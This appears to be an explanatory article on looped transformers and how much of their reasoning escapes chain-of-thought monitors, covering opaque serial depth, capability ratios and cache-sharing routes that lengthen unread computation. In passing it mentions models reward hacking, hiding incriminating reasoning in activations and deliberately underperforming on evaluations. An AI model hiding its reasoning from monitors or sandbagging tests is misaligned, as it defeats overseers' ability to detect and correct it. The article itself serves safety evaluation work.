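# How much reasoning in looped transformers escapes text-based chain-of-thought monitors

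## How looped transformers reason and what a text monitor sees

A looped transformer is a language model that runs the same block of layers several times before it produces each piece of text. In an ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer runs once. Looping lets a model do more computation per word with the same weights, but the extra computation produces no text. This matters for AI safety because developers supervise many models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. A text monitor is a person or program that reads this text but cannot see the model's internal numbers. Machine learning writer Raschka traces looping back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. It drew wide attention only in September 2026, after a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses it. *What’s neuralese and why is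 everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains the report for lay readers.

### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A transformer reads and writes tokens: words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and then sends the vectors up through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. Its attention part lets every position in the text draw on the positions before it, and its feed-forward part then transforms each position's vector separately. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, write the two steps like this, where h is the set of vectors and l is the number of the layer:

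h(l + ½) = h(l) + Attention(h(l))

h(l + 1) = h(l + ½) + FeedForward(h(l + ½))

The vectors between layers are the model's hidden states. After the top layer, an output step converts the last position's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the system picks a token. The computation from input tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass. The system then adds the new token to the end of the input and begins the next forward pass.

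A model with 48 layers applies all 48 to choose its next token, whether it is adding two digits or partway through a proof. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but layer 20 cannot start until layer 19 has finished, so the number of layers limits how many steps that depend on one another can fit in a single pass.

A longer prompt does not get around this limit. Attention at a given layer reads what earlier positions held at that same layer, so it carries information forward along the text and up through the layers, but never back down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the chain of thought is an ordinary transformer's only route from its late layers back to its early ones. The model writes down an intermediate result, the written token enters at the first layer, and the next pass can start from it.

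Li and colleagues proved that writing intermediate steps expands the range of problems a transformer can solve. With a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class that circuits of constant depth can handle. If it first writes m intermediate tokens, it can compute anything that a Boolean circuit of m gates can. But if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model stays inside AC⁰. They also trained transformers on four tasks: modular addition, which splits easily into parallel parts, and composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, which researchers believe are inherently serial. A shallow model could do the last three tasks with written steps, but without them the models needed great depth or failed outright. The theorems concern what happens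 as inputs grow, so we can't use them to work out how many layers a particular question takes.

### One looped pass, step by step

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, the looped model that researchers have studied most closely for hidden reasoning. Hidden reasoning is task-relevant computation whose content never appears in the written tokens. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers: two opening layers, a block of four that repeats, and two closing layers. The loop count, T, is the number of times the block runs for one token.

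1. The opening layers turn the input tokens x into an embedding, e = P(x).
2. The program draws a starting state s₀ at random.
3. The repeated block takes the embedding and the current state and returns a new state, sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁). Inside the block, a learned matrix first merges the two inputs into one vector, which then passes through the four layers.
4. The third step repeats, with the same weights every time, until the block has run T times.
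5. The closing layers turn the final state into probabilities for the next token, p = C(s_T), and the system picks a token.

Geiping and colleagues compare feeding the embedding in again at every loop to gradient descent, which improves a guess gradually and uses the data at each step. If the embedding came in only at the start, the final state would depend only on the starting point. With the embedding present at every loop, the model can settle on much the same final state from different starting points. They also drew the loop count at random during training, with an average of 32, so that users can choose how long the model loops.

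Effective depth is the number of layers that a model applies per token, counting repeats:

effective depth = fixed layers + T × looped layers

For Huginn at 32 loops this gives 4 + 32 × 4 = 132.

The Ouro models that Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* have a simpler layout, with no separate opening or closing layers. The model converts tokens to vectors, runs the entire stack of layers T times, and then applies the output step. Ouro-2.6B has 48 layers and four loops, so its effective depth is 48 × 4 = 192. Looped models can differ greatly in depth, however. Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model that runs 22 layers twice, for a total of 44 layer applications, which is fewer than Ouro-2.6B makes in a single loop.

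| Model | Fixed layers | Looped layers | Loop count (T) | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 0 | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 0 | 24 | 4 | 96 |
| Huginn | 4 | 4 | 32 | 132 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0 | 48 | 4 | 192 |

The last column is best read as a maximum, because the loop count can vary from token to token. Ouro has an exit gate, a small learned function that estimates after each loop the probability that the model should stop there. Once the accumulated probability crosses a threshold, the model uses that loop's prediction. Raschka notes that the released code runs all four loops anyway and then selects one. Huginn can stop when two successive loops give nearly the same prediction. Under that rule, it averaged 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics.

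A high loop count does not prove that the loops do anything useful. In one of Geiping and colleagues' failed training runs, the model learned early on to ignore the incoming state, and it predicted text equally well with one loop or 32. Huginn, the model from the successful run, was tested on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with written reasoning allowed. Under strict scoring, it solved none with one loop and 34.8% with 32. Part of that gap must come from stopping a model after one loop when it was trained to use more. A fairer comparison is with a matching model that Geiping and colleagues trained to make a single pass. After 180 billion training tokens, the single-pass model scored 1.8% and the looped model 9.0%, though the looped model also used far more computation per token.

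Adding loops can lower accuracy. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the version that Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned for reasoning, scored 3% with one loop on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. It scored 52% with two loops, 70% with three, 65% with four (the number used in training) and 39% with eight.

Raschka notes that a looped transformer repeats its layers on the same token, whereas a recurrent neural network carries a hidden state from one token to the next. In the standard setup, each loop on a new token uses only what the same loop computed for earlier tokens. The final loop's result can therefore reach the first loop of the next token only through the written token.

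The effective-depth formula bounds the unread stretch of computation only for models that keep a separate cache for each loop. Transformers cache attention data for earlier tokens, and keeping a separate set for each loop takes up memory. Geiping and colleagues tried letting loops share cache entries, and also tried starting each token from the previous token's final state. Either change lets hidden results travel from token to token without passing through the text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that with a shared cache, the unread chain of computation can grow with the number of tokens. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro could keep only the last loop's cache while generating, which cut cache memory fourfold and lowered its GSM8K score only from 78.92 to 78.85. By the same logic, this shortcut lets results from late loops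 reach the early loops of later tokens.

### What reaches the monitor

Korbak and colleagues describe a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning, along with other relevant information, and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or review it more closely. A text monitor sees the model's reasoning only as a sequence of tokens. It doesn't receive hidden states or the predictions from each loop, and the text doesn't show how many loops produced it.

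A single token can record only a small fraction of Huginn's internal state. The model's vocabulary has 65,536 entries, so the choice of one token conveys at most 16 bits. The hidden state behind that token is 5,280 numbers, or about 84,000 bits if each number takes 16 bits. The ratio doesn't measure hidden reasoning, because much of that state may have no bearing on the task. A text monitor has no access to the hidden state, but researchers with access to the model can try to read it. For example, *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) applies two decoding methods to the states between Huginn's blocks.

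Every transformer produces each token through hidden computation, so a text monitor can't read any of the work behind an ordinary model's one-word answer. Looping increases the amount of hidden computation between one readable token and the next. If a problem needs 192 layer applications in sequence, an ordinary 48-layer model can do them in four passes, and a monitor can read the three intermediate tokens it writes before the answer. Ouro-2.6B can do the same number in one pass and write only the answer, which leaves the monitor no intermediate tokens to read. The ordinary model's three tokens may or may not have told the monitor anything useful.

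### Needing to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why the chain of thought may be worth monitoring. The first is necessity, since an ordinary transformer has to use written text as working memory on tasks too hard for a single pass. People can usually follow that text because the model learned its language from human writing. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they could do without it. Models caught exploiting flaws in their training tasks have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning, whether or not they needed to.

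Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that both reasons have gaps. A model might write out the harmless part of its reasoning and keep the incriminating part in its activations. Some dangerous actions may require little reasoning. It is also unclear how much of monitoring's success so far is due to necessity and how much to propensity, which matters here because looping directly threatens only necessity.

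Effective depth determines which tasks are too long for one pass, so increasing it means some tasks no longer require written notes. Korbak and colleagues cite Geiping and colleagues' design as one that might remove the need to verbalize. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) agree that recurrence should lower the expectation that models must think out loud. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, they propose measuring the longest computation that passes through no human-readable step.

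In principle, loops can replace written reasoning steps. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) proves that, for any ordinary transformer that writes m reasoning steps, some looped transformer with slightly more layers reaches the same output in m loops. The looped transformer needs m dummy tokens appended to its input as blank workspace, and a monitor would see only those tokens in place of the reasoning. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a partial replacement, in which one written token summarizes several consecutive steps and the steps in between stay hidden.

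Both constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The second paper notes that next-token training does not supervise the hidden steps, so a model may struggle to learn them from pretraining alone. The first construction needs one loop per written step, so Ouro's four loops would replace only four steps, while Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples up to 32,000 tokens long.

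How concerning looping is therefore depends largely on how much depth it adds. Sheffield and colleagues treat a 60-layer stack run twice as comparable to an ordinary 120-layer model. Raschka likewise regards looping as another way to make a model bigger, and doubts that it obscures the chain of thought much. Sheffield and colleagues are more concerned, because ordinary models have deepened so slowly that even doubling depth through loops equals years of normal growth, and developers can raise the loop count much further. Judging by the table, Raschka's view fits Nanbeige4.2-3B well, but it is harder to apply to a model whose loop count someone can raise after training.

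A looped model's propensity to write out its reasoning depends more on training than on architecture. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the Ouro-Thinking models on about 8.3 million examples, mostly mathematics and code, drawn from collections of worked reasoning. The resulting models still write out reasoning before they answer. The loop itself does not reward a model for leaving steps out of its text, but developers may do so for other reasons, such as reducing cost. Korbak and colleagues caution that penalizing the length of the chain of thought could lead a model to skip important steps. A model with more effective depth can leave out more of these steps and still answer correctly.

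## Choosing which hidden share to measure

The hidden share of a model's reasoning depends on what counts as reasoning and what counts as written. The most literal method is to count arithmetic operations. A transformer performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so an ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters performs about 2.8 billion per token. Suppose the only visible part is the choice of one token from a vocabulary of 65,536, the size of Huginn's. That choice takes about 65,000 comparisons, so 99.998% of the operations are hidden. Running the same model's layers four times raises the figure to 99.999%.

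Every language model scores close to 100% on this measure, whether or not it loops. Writing more doesn't lower the score, because each extra token adds another 2.8 billion hidden operations. A model that writes out every step of a proof gets the same score as one that gives only the answer.

Comparing total operations doesn't help either. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on training looped models, compares a looped model of 1.4 billion parameters with an ordinary one of 3.9 billion, because the two need about the same computation per token when the smaller model loops three times. An operation count doesn't distinguish them, because it leaves out how many of the operations must happen one after another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore measure depth, the length of the chain of dependent steps, which increases with looping but not with wider layers.

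### Four quantities

Capacity, formally called opaque serial depth, is the longest chain of computation that a model can run between one readable step and the next. Sheffield and colleagues note that an evaluator can determine a model's depth before training begins, from the architecture, the training recipe and the intended deployment settings. The drawback is that ordinary post-training doesn't affect the measure, so a model's depth stays the same even if reinforcement learning turns its chain of thought into gibberish.

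Capability is what the model can solve when it must answer without writing out its reasoning. Researchers report it as accuracy or as a no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that the model solves half the time under that restriction.

Use is how much a particular answer depends on steps the model did not write down. Researchers estimate it by altering the text or the loops and checking whether the answer changes.

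Detection concerns what a monitor misses. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) measure this with a monitorability score in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. The score compares how often a monitor flags a factor that changed the answer with the minimum rate at which it should flag one.

A model can score high on one of these and low on another. Raising Huginn's loop count from 4 to 256 increases its capacity about fiftyfold, from an effective depth of 20 layers to 1,028. Yet its capability barely changes. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* reports that its accuracy on GSM8K without written reasoning rose only from 3.11% to 4.62%, and never exceeded 4.93% at any loop count tested. Judging Huginn by depth alone would greatly overestimate how much reasoning it can do without writing it out.

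### A ratio for capability

Capability probably comes closest to what people have in mind when they ask for a hidden share, and a simple ratio can turn it into a percentage. This definition is illustrative and not a standard measure:

capability ratio = (accuracy without CoT − chance) / (accuracy with CoT − chance)

Chance is the accuracy of random guessing. Subtracting it matters because a model that guesses on ten-option questions gets 10% of them right without reasoning. A ratio of 0 means that the model does no better than guessing unless it writes out its reasoning, and a ratio of 1 means that writing it out does not improve accuracy.

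Take an invented looped model that answers ten-option questions, so that chance is 10%. With written reasoning it scores 90% at any loop count. Without it, the model scores 20% at one loop and 35% at three:

one loop: (20 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 12.5%

three loops: (35 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 31%

At three loops, the model keeps 31% of its above-chance accuracy when it cannot write out its reasoning. This figure is based on scores on a set of questions, so it doesn't mean that 31% of the reasoning behind a typical response is hidden.

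The ratio also depends heavily on the mix of questions. Suppose half of the invented questions are easy and half are hard. At three loops, the model scores 60% on the easy half without writing and 95% with it, a ratio of 59%. On the hard half, it scores 10% without writing and 85% with it, a ratio of zero. The averages are still 35% and 90%, so the overall ratio is still 31%, which describes neither half. If four-fifths of the questions are hard, the overall ratio falls to 13%, almost exactly the figure for one loop on the original set. A change in the mix can therefore cancel out the effect of two extra loops. Comparisons between loop counts need the same questions throughout, and preferably a separate ratio for each level of difficulty.

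Very hard questions make the ratio noisy. A model that scores 11% without written reasoning and 12% with it has a ratio of 50%, but on 100 questions those scores are only one and two correct answers above the 10% expected from guessing, so luck could explain both. The ratio can also rise because written reasoning got worse. If the invented model's accuracy with writing fell from 90% to 60% while its accuracy without writing stayed at 20%, the ratio would rise from 12.5% to 20% with no improvement in silent reasoning. Anyone reporting the ratio should therefore include both accuracies.

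Real results show the same sensitivity. With 16 loops and no written reasoning, Huginn solved 19% of one-digit arithmetic questions such as (9 + 8) × 2, but under 5% of GSM8K. GSM8K answers are numbers, not multiple-choice options, so guessing would score close to zero. With 64 loops, Huginn scored 4.70% on GSM8K without written reasoning. With written reasoning, it scored 24.87% under a strict scoring rule and 38.13% under a more flexible one. The score without written reasoning is therefore 19% or 12% of the score with it, depending on the rule.

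### Why capability does not show use

A model that can solve a problem silently may still solve it in writing. Suppose a model can multiply 17 by 24 without writing anything, but a user asks for its working. It writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. It may have added the two written numbers, or its loops may have computed 408 before it wrote anything. The text and the model's accuracy without CoT are the same in both cases. A researcher could test whether the model used the written numbers by changing 340 to 350 and seeing whether the answer becomes 418.

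*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) tests only difficult tasks, because on easy ones the text may be a rationalization unconnected to the real computation. One of its measures, coverage, is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. A language model graded correct answers from five reasoning models on hard benchmarks, and average coverage ranged from 95% to 99%. That is reassuring about those models, but coverage doesn't measure whether a model used the written reasoning to reach its answer. A looped model could find the answer in its loops, write out a complete derivation afterwards, and still get the top coverage score.

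Low capability without a chain of thought is more informative. If a model fails without writing and succeeds with it, the model must be using the tokens, but it may not be using the meaning of the words. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) cites an experiment in which models benefited from meaningless filler tokens, because each extra position gives a transformer more room for parallel computation. Removing the chain of thought removes those positions along with the words. The resulting drop in accuracy shows that the model needed the tokens, but a monitor reading them might still have learned nothing.

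### Faithful text and monitorable text

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is monitorable if a monitor can use it to detect something specific, such as a harmful action. Emmons and colleagues point out that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, since that would require reading a model's internal computation as a reasoning process. Researchers can test monitorability, but each result holds only for the monitor and behavior tested.

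*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests faithfulness and monitorability quite differently. In the faithfulness test, a predictor sees the model's answer and chain of thought for one question, then predicts the model's answer to a similar question. In the monitorability test, the researchers make a change that alters the model's answer, and a monitor must detect the change's influence from the chain of thought alone.

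In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report two studies that show why evidence for one property can't replace evidence for the other. In one study, an open-weight reasoning model analyzed code for security flaws, and a jury of three OpenAI models graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors saw the code, the model's reasoning and answer, and a reference answer. On 59 held-out cases, the jury's grade matched the human grade 42% of the time. Grading every analysis as correct would have matched it 53% of the time. In one case, the model claimed that null characters embedded in a string would cause a buffer overflow. The jury accepted this claim, but the overflow can't happen that way because the functions involved all stop at the same null character.

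The jury had enough information, since a human expert with the same materials agreed with the original human labels much more often than the jury did. So a monitor can fail for reasons unrelated to unfaithful text. There was also some evidence that the stated reasoning reflected real computation. When Li, Ma and colleagues suppressed an internal signal associated with identifying vulnerabilities, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. That gap is small, and they don't present it as proof of faithfulness.

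In their other study, they added a line to factual questions saying that an expert endorsed a particular wrong answer, then asked a monitor to identify when the model had switched to that answer. The monitor got all 22 test cases right, but so did a rule based only on the final answer. Most of the reasoning texts mentioned the expert, but seven tests did not locate where in the network the hint took effect, so it remains unknown whether the texts described the hint's influence accurately.

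If a rule that uses only the answer scores as well as a text monitor, a test of a looped model provides no evidence about the text. Extra loops could then remove all useful content from the chain of thought without changing the monitor's score. Running the rule and the monitor on the same cases is an easy way to check whether their scores match.

A monitor can be good enough even if the text isn't fully faithful to the model's reasoning. Schulz notes that a model may pad its chain of thought with irrelevant reasoning, or think silently about harmless tasks, without undermining a safety argument. The argument holds as long as the model cannot reason its way to a catastrophic action without the monitor catching it.

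### Matching the quantity to the decision

Developers choose an architecture before they have a trained model to test, so capacity is the natural quantity for that decision. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body for AI developers, recommends that developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, all else equal, until interpretability methods offer similar insight. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) proposes that companies report opaque serial depth for internal prototypes as well as released models, partly because dropping a design is cheaper early on. Huginn's results suggest that high depth is a reason to test further but isn't conclusive on its own. Once a prototype exists, Redwood Research would also compare the new design's gain in capability without CoT to its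 gain in overall capability, and check the result against the historical trend. This avoids some of the problems with a single ratio because it tracks changes on a fixed set of tasks.

For a release decision, Schulz proposes a two-part safety case in which the developer shows first that the model lacks dangerous capabilities without its chain of thought, and then that a monitor can detect any dangerous capability that the chain of thought makes possible. The first part requires the model's absolute success rate on dangerous tasks without a chain of thought, rather than the capability ratio, because if a model can carry out a dangerous task silently, it doesn't matter how much better it does in writing. An evaluator can overestimate that rate by blocking the chain of thought but letting the model reason in its reply. Underestimating it is more dangerous, and can happen if the evaluator doesn't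 draw out the model's full ability or the model deliberately underperforms.

Trusting a monitor requires results showing how well that monitor detects the kind of behavior it is supposed to catch. Evidence about whether the model uses its text to reach its answers helps to show how long that trust is likely to last. If the answers don't depend on the text, the monitor relies on the model's tendency to write out its reasoning anyway, which further training could change.

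| Decision | Quantity needed | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an architecture | Capacity | Opaque serial depth at the highest loop count planned for deployment |
| Releasing a model | Capability, then detection | Success rate on dangerous tasks without written reasoning; for dangerous tasks that require writing, how often a monitor catches them |
| Trusting a monitor | Detection, supported by use | The monitor's accuracy compared with an answer-only rule; tests of whether answers depend on the text |

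## Bounding hidden computation from the architecture

An evaluator can bound a model's opaque serial depth from its design alone, using the number and width of its layers, the loop count and the rules for what passes from one token to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, published the first formal definition in March 2026. Sheffield and colleagues, at Redwood Research, published a version with stricter rules for what counts as readable in September. Both groups count steps in a circuit instead of layers, because "layer" has no fixed meaning. A single attention layer contains several operations that must run in order, and a new architecture may not divide clearly into layers.

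### Counting steps in a circuit

A circuit breaks a computation into simple operations, called gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow gates that combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, and gates that apply a function to a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest route from input to output, so a set of gates running in parallel adds at most one to the depth. Summing 4,096 numbers takes 4,095 additions but a depth of only 12, because each round of adding pairs halves how many numbers are left.

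The smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps, a multiplication and an activation function. The second takes four: a multiplication, two rounds of addition to sum its four inputs, and an activation function. The output takes three steps, for a total of nine.

Many circuits compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one:

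depth(f) = the minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

Without a limit on size, the shallowest circuit might be a lookup table that lists the right output for every possible input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the circuit's size grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of parameters. The evaluator then marks points in the circuit as readable, such as the prompt and each written token. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between two readable points that doesn't pass through a third.

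Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so each published figure is an upper bound, given by the depth of some circuit that performs the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum context length, both by hand and with a program they wrote. The program's bounds are about 28% higher because it misses shortcuts that a person can find.

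| Model | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

An upper bound can rule out hidden chains of steps longer than the bound, but it is less reliable for ranking models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concluded from one 28-layer example that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, probably have lower depth than ordinary models. But in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) ran the same program on the newer Gemma 4 family and got depth bounds of 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for an ordinary model with 31 billion. Either the first conclusion doesn't generalize or the program overestimates depth much more for one model than for the other.

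### The Redwood Research formula

Sheffield and colleagues keep most of this definition but let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values. One gate can then do operations that would otherwise take several steps, and a 32-bit value can hold two of the 16-bit numbers that models often use. Under these rules, the bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the model's earlier figure. Because a depth figure is informative only when compared with another calculated the same way, Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's.

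For a standard transformer they give an approximation:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the width of the hidden state, S is the number of tokens in the context, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. Nearly all the depth comes from sums. Each layer has four sums over roughly d numbers, and its attention part also sums over the S tokens. The 17 covers a shorter sum inside each attention head, the extra width of the feed-forward part and a few single operations. The approximation assumes that every layer attends to the whole context. Most layers in Gemma 3 1B attend only to a window of 512 tokens, but the formula still gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, about 1% above the detailed count.

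Take an invented model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens. The logarithms are 12 and 17:

32 × (4 × 12 + 17 + 17) = 32 × 82 = 2,624

Now suppose the developer loops the middle 24 layers three times and runs the other eight once. The effective depth is 8 + 3 × 24 = 80 layers:

80 × 82 = 6,560

The bound rises by a factor of 2.5. Merging the input embedding back in, as Huginn does, would add only about a dozen steps per loop.

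Sheffield and colleagues estimate that, if past trends continue, the depth of ordinary models will grow by about 22% a year. At that rate, a 2.5-fold increase would take about four and a half years.

### Why a long chain of thought leaves the bound unchanged

A monitor can read every written token, so an opaque path ends at each one. If the ordinary 32-layer model writes 10,000 tokens, the whole run may contain a chain of 26 million dependent steps, but no opaque path within it is longer than 2,624 steps. For the looped version the limit is 6,560 steps, however much it writes. The limit grows only logarithmically with context length. Doubling the context adds one step per layer, which raises the ordinary model's limit by about 1%.

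Attention doesn't get around this limit, because it carries results from earlier tokens only upward through the layers. A path of computation therefore reaches the top after 32 layers, no matter how many tokens it crosses.

### What counts as readable

All of this assumes that the written token is readable, and Sheffield and colleagues set three conditions for treating it that way. Pretraining must have taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point, which can be prose, code or images. Developers must not have added new outputs that lack such a meaning, and they must not have changed the model so that it treats its tokens as a different kind of data. As a safeguard, Sheffield and colleagues also require that training never send gradients back through the token, because that would tune it as a signal to the next pass regardless of what it means to a person.

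Reinforcement learning on written reasoning meets these conditions, even with heavy penalties on length. A chain of thought in newly invented tokens doesn't, because those tokens never had a human meaning.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave more to the evaluator's judgment. They suggest checking whether someone who reads the point in question can answer questions about the model's reasoning, and how strongly training pushed that point to resemble human writing. The two approaches can give very different answers for methods that feed the model a blend of several likely tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the blend as readable, since it consists of tokens and the model's training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model never saw blends in pretraining. For 1,000 such steps by the invented 32-layer model, the depth is about 2,600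 under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' approach and about 2.6 million under Sheffield and colleagues'.

Google's DiffusionGemma is a real model with the same problem. It begins with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly, in up to 48 steps. Between steps it passes along the current tokens and also a vector for each position, which blends the embeddings of the tokens that the model considers likely there. Engels and colleagues calculated the depth both ways:

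vectors unreadable: 608,016 / 21,235 = 28.6 times the ordinary counterpart

vectors readable: 23,571 / 21,235 = 1.1 times

The ordinary counterpart is the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. The higher figure is a worst case because DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which cuts its depth to about a third.

To decide between the two figures, Engels and colleagues limited the vectors to either the eight most likely tokens at each position or the tokens with a probability of at least 3%. Under either limit, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They then examined the remaining tokens in 800 conversations. Most of the tokens above the 3% cutoff were guesses at the final text at or near that position, but the top eight included many that were hard to interpret.

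Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, and they doubt that interpretability work of this kind can fully replace a readable chain of thought. The disagreement is partly because their rule must be applied before training, when nobody can run the experiment. Once the model exists, the experiment is good evidence for the lower figure, because it forced the model to work from a handful of tokens instead of only showing that someone could decode the vectors. The result covers only this version of DiffusionGemma and these benchmarks. Engels and colleagues warn that it relies on a design choice that pulls the vectors toward token embeddings, and that extensive reinforcement learning could make a model's hidden states much more opaque.

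The same test could apply to a looped model. An evaluator would replace the state between loops with a blend of its few most likely tokens and measure accuracy again. If accuracy stayed about the same, those states could arguably be called readable. The longest unread stretch in the invented looped model, which has four fixed layers at each end, would then be 28 layers, or 2,296 steps instead of 6,560. Even readable states would show less than a good chain of thought. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, if one state reads "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7", an observer learns that the model changed its guess but not why.

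### Hidden state that passes from token to token

A looped transformer repeats layers within a token, so each chain of hidden steps still ends when the model outputs that token. Other designs pass a hidden state from one token to the next, so their opaque depth grows with the length of the output.

The standard example is Coconut, a method from Meta in which the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of writing a token. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that 1,000 such steps would multiply the depth by 1,000. The invented 32-layer model would then have a depth of 32,000 layers. The looped version would have to run its middle block 1,333 times on a single token to match that depth.

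Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine the two routes in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*. Their model writes an ordinary token at every step, then a small gate merges the token's embedding with the final hidden state and feeds the result into the first layer. A monitor sees normal text but doesn't read the hidden state passed along with it. They note that this doesn't increase total serial depth, since 1,000 passes through 32 layers make 32,000 layers in either design. But here all 32,000 layers can form one unread path, whereas in an ordinary transformer the text interrupts the chain after every pass.

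Developers would have reasons to adopt this design. At one billion parameters, the full-bandwidth models matched or approached ordinary ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text, while using less than 1% more computation per token. Their written reasoning was also often shorter. But the models may use only a small part of the new depth. Wang, Cai and colleagues trained them with repeated passes over the same text, where each pass carries the hidden state one token further. Passes beyond the third did not change the hidden states or the prediction loss, which suggests that the useful chains were only a few tokens long on ordinary text.

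An architecture's name doesn't show which group it belongs to. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) describes a design with 48 encoder layers and 48 decoder layers, in which the decoder's final state also feeds into the next token's computation. Each token passes through 96 layers, but after 1,000 tokens the path through the decoder is 48,000 layers long. Zhang has not yet established that the design improves reasoning.

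### When loops share a cache

A looped transformer can also carry state across tokens if its loops share a cache of attention data to save memory. The 6,560-step bound assumes that each loop keeps its own cache. *LoopKV* (2026) reports that these separate caches use 768 kibibytes per token in Ouro-1.4B, so developers have an incentive to share them between loops.

Suppose that every loop in the invented model reads the data that the third loop stored. The opaque path can then run like this:

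1. The model processes the first token through all three loops and stores the third loop's results.
2. It writes a token, and a monitor reads it.
3. The first loop on the next token reads the stored results directly, without relying on the written token.
4. The second and third loops build on them, and the third loop stores its own results for the token after that.

Each new token adds two loops, or 48 layers, to the path. After 1,000 tokens the path is 80 + 999 × 48 = 48,032 layers long, or about 3.9 million steps. When each loop has its own cache, it is 6,560 steps. The written tokens could be pure filler, since they only have to trigger another pass.

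Geiping and colleagues tried a version of this on Huginn without retraining it. They gave the loops a fixed number of storage slots. With 16 slots, the 17th loop overwrites what the first loop stored, so the first loop on the next token reads the 17th loop's results. With only four slots, Huginn scored 5.86 on a conversation test, compared with 5.63 under its standard settings.

Sharing a cache between loops doesn't always break the bound. *Architectures and KV Replay for Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (2026) describes designs in which later loops reuse the first loop's cache. This gives late loops access to early results, and an ordinary transformer already allows information to flow in that direction.

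Sharing the last loop's cache also reduces some models' performance much more than others'. Prairie, Ryan and colleagues tested this on a set of language benchmarks in *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026). Huginn's score fell only from 40.97 to 40.53, but Ouro-1.4B's fell from 54.57 to 25.17. *LoopKV* also reports significant losses for Ouro-1.4B. Zhu and colleagues had found almost no loss on GSM8K, perhaps because they shared the cache only while the model was generating text. Prairie and colleagues then developed a training method that makes sharing work. *LSTM-Style Looped Transformers with Shared KV Caches* (2026) also trains small models to read the last loop's cache throughout the looped block.

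Trained models have this route, but there are signs that they make little use of it. Prairie and colleagues attribute successful sharing to loops that settle on nearly the same final state with or without it. In two small models that tolerated sharing, the final states differed by at most 1.69% on average, so these models gain little from the longer route. The LSTM-style models' training also includes a term that rewards agreement between shared and ordinary cache entries, which discourages them from using the route for anything new. Reinforcement learning on long outputs could encourage more use of the route, because it would reward any use that led to more correct answers.

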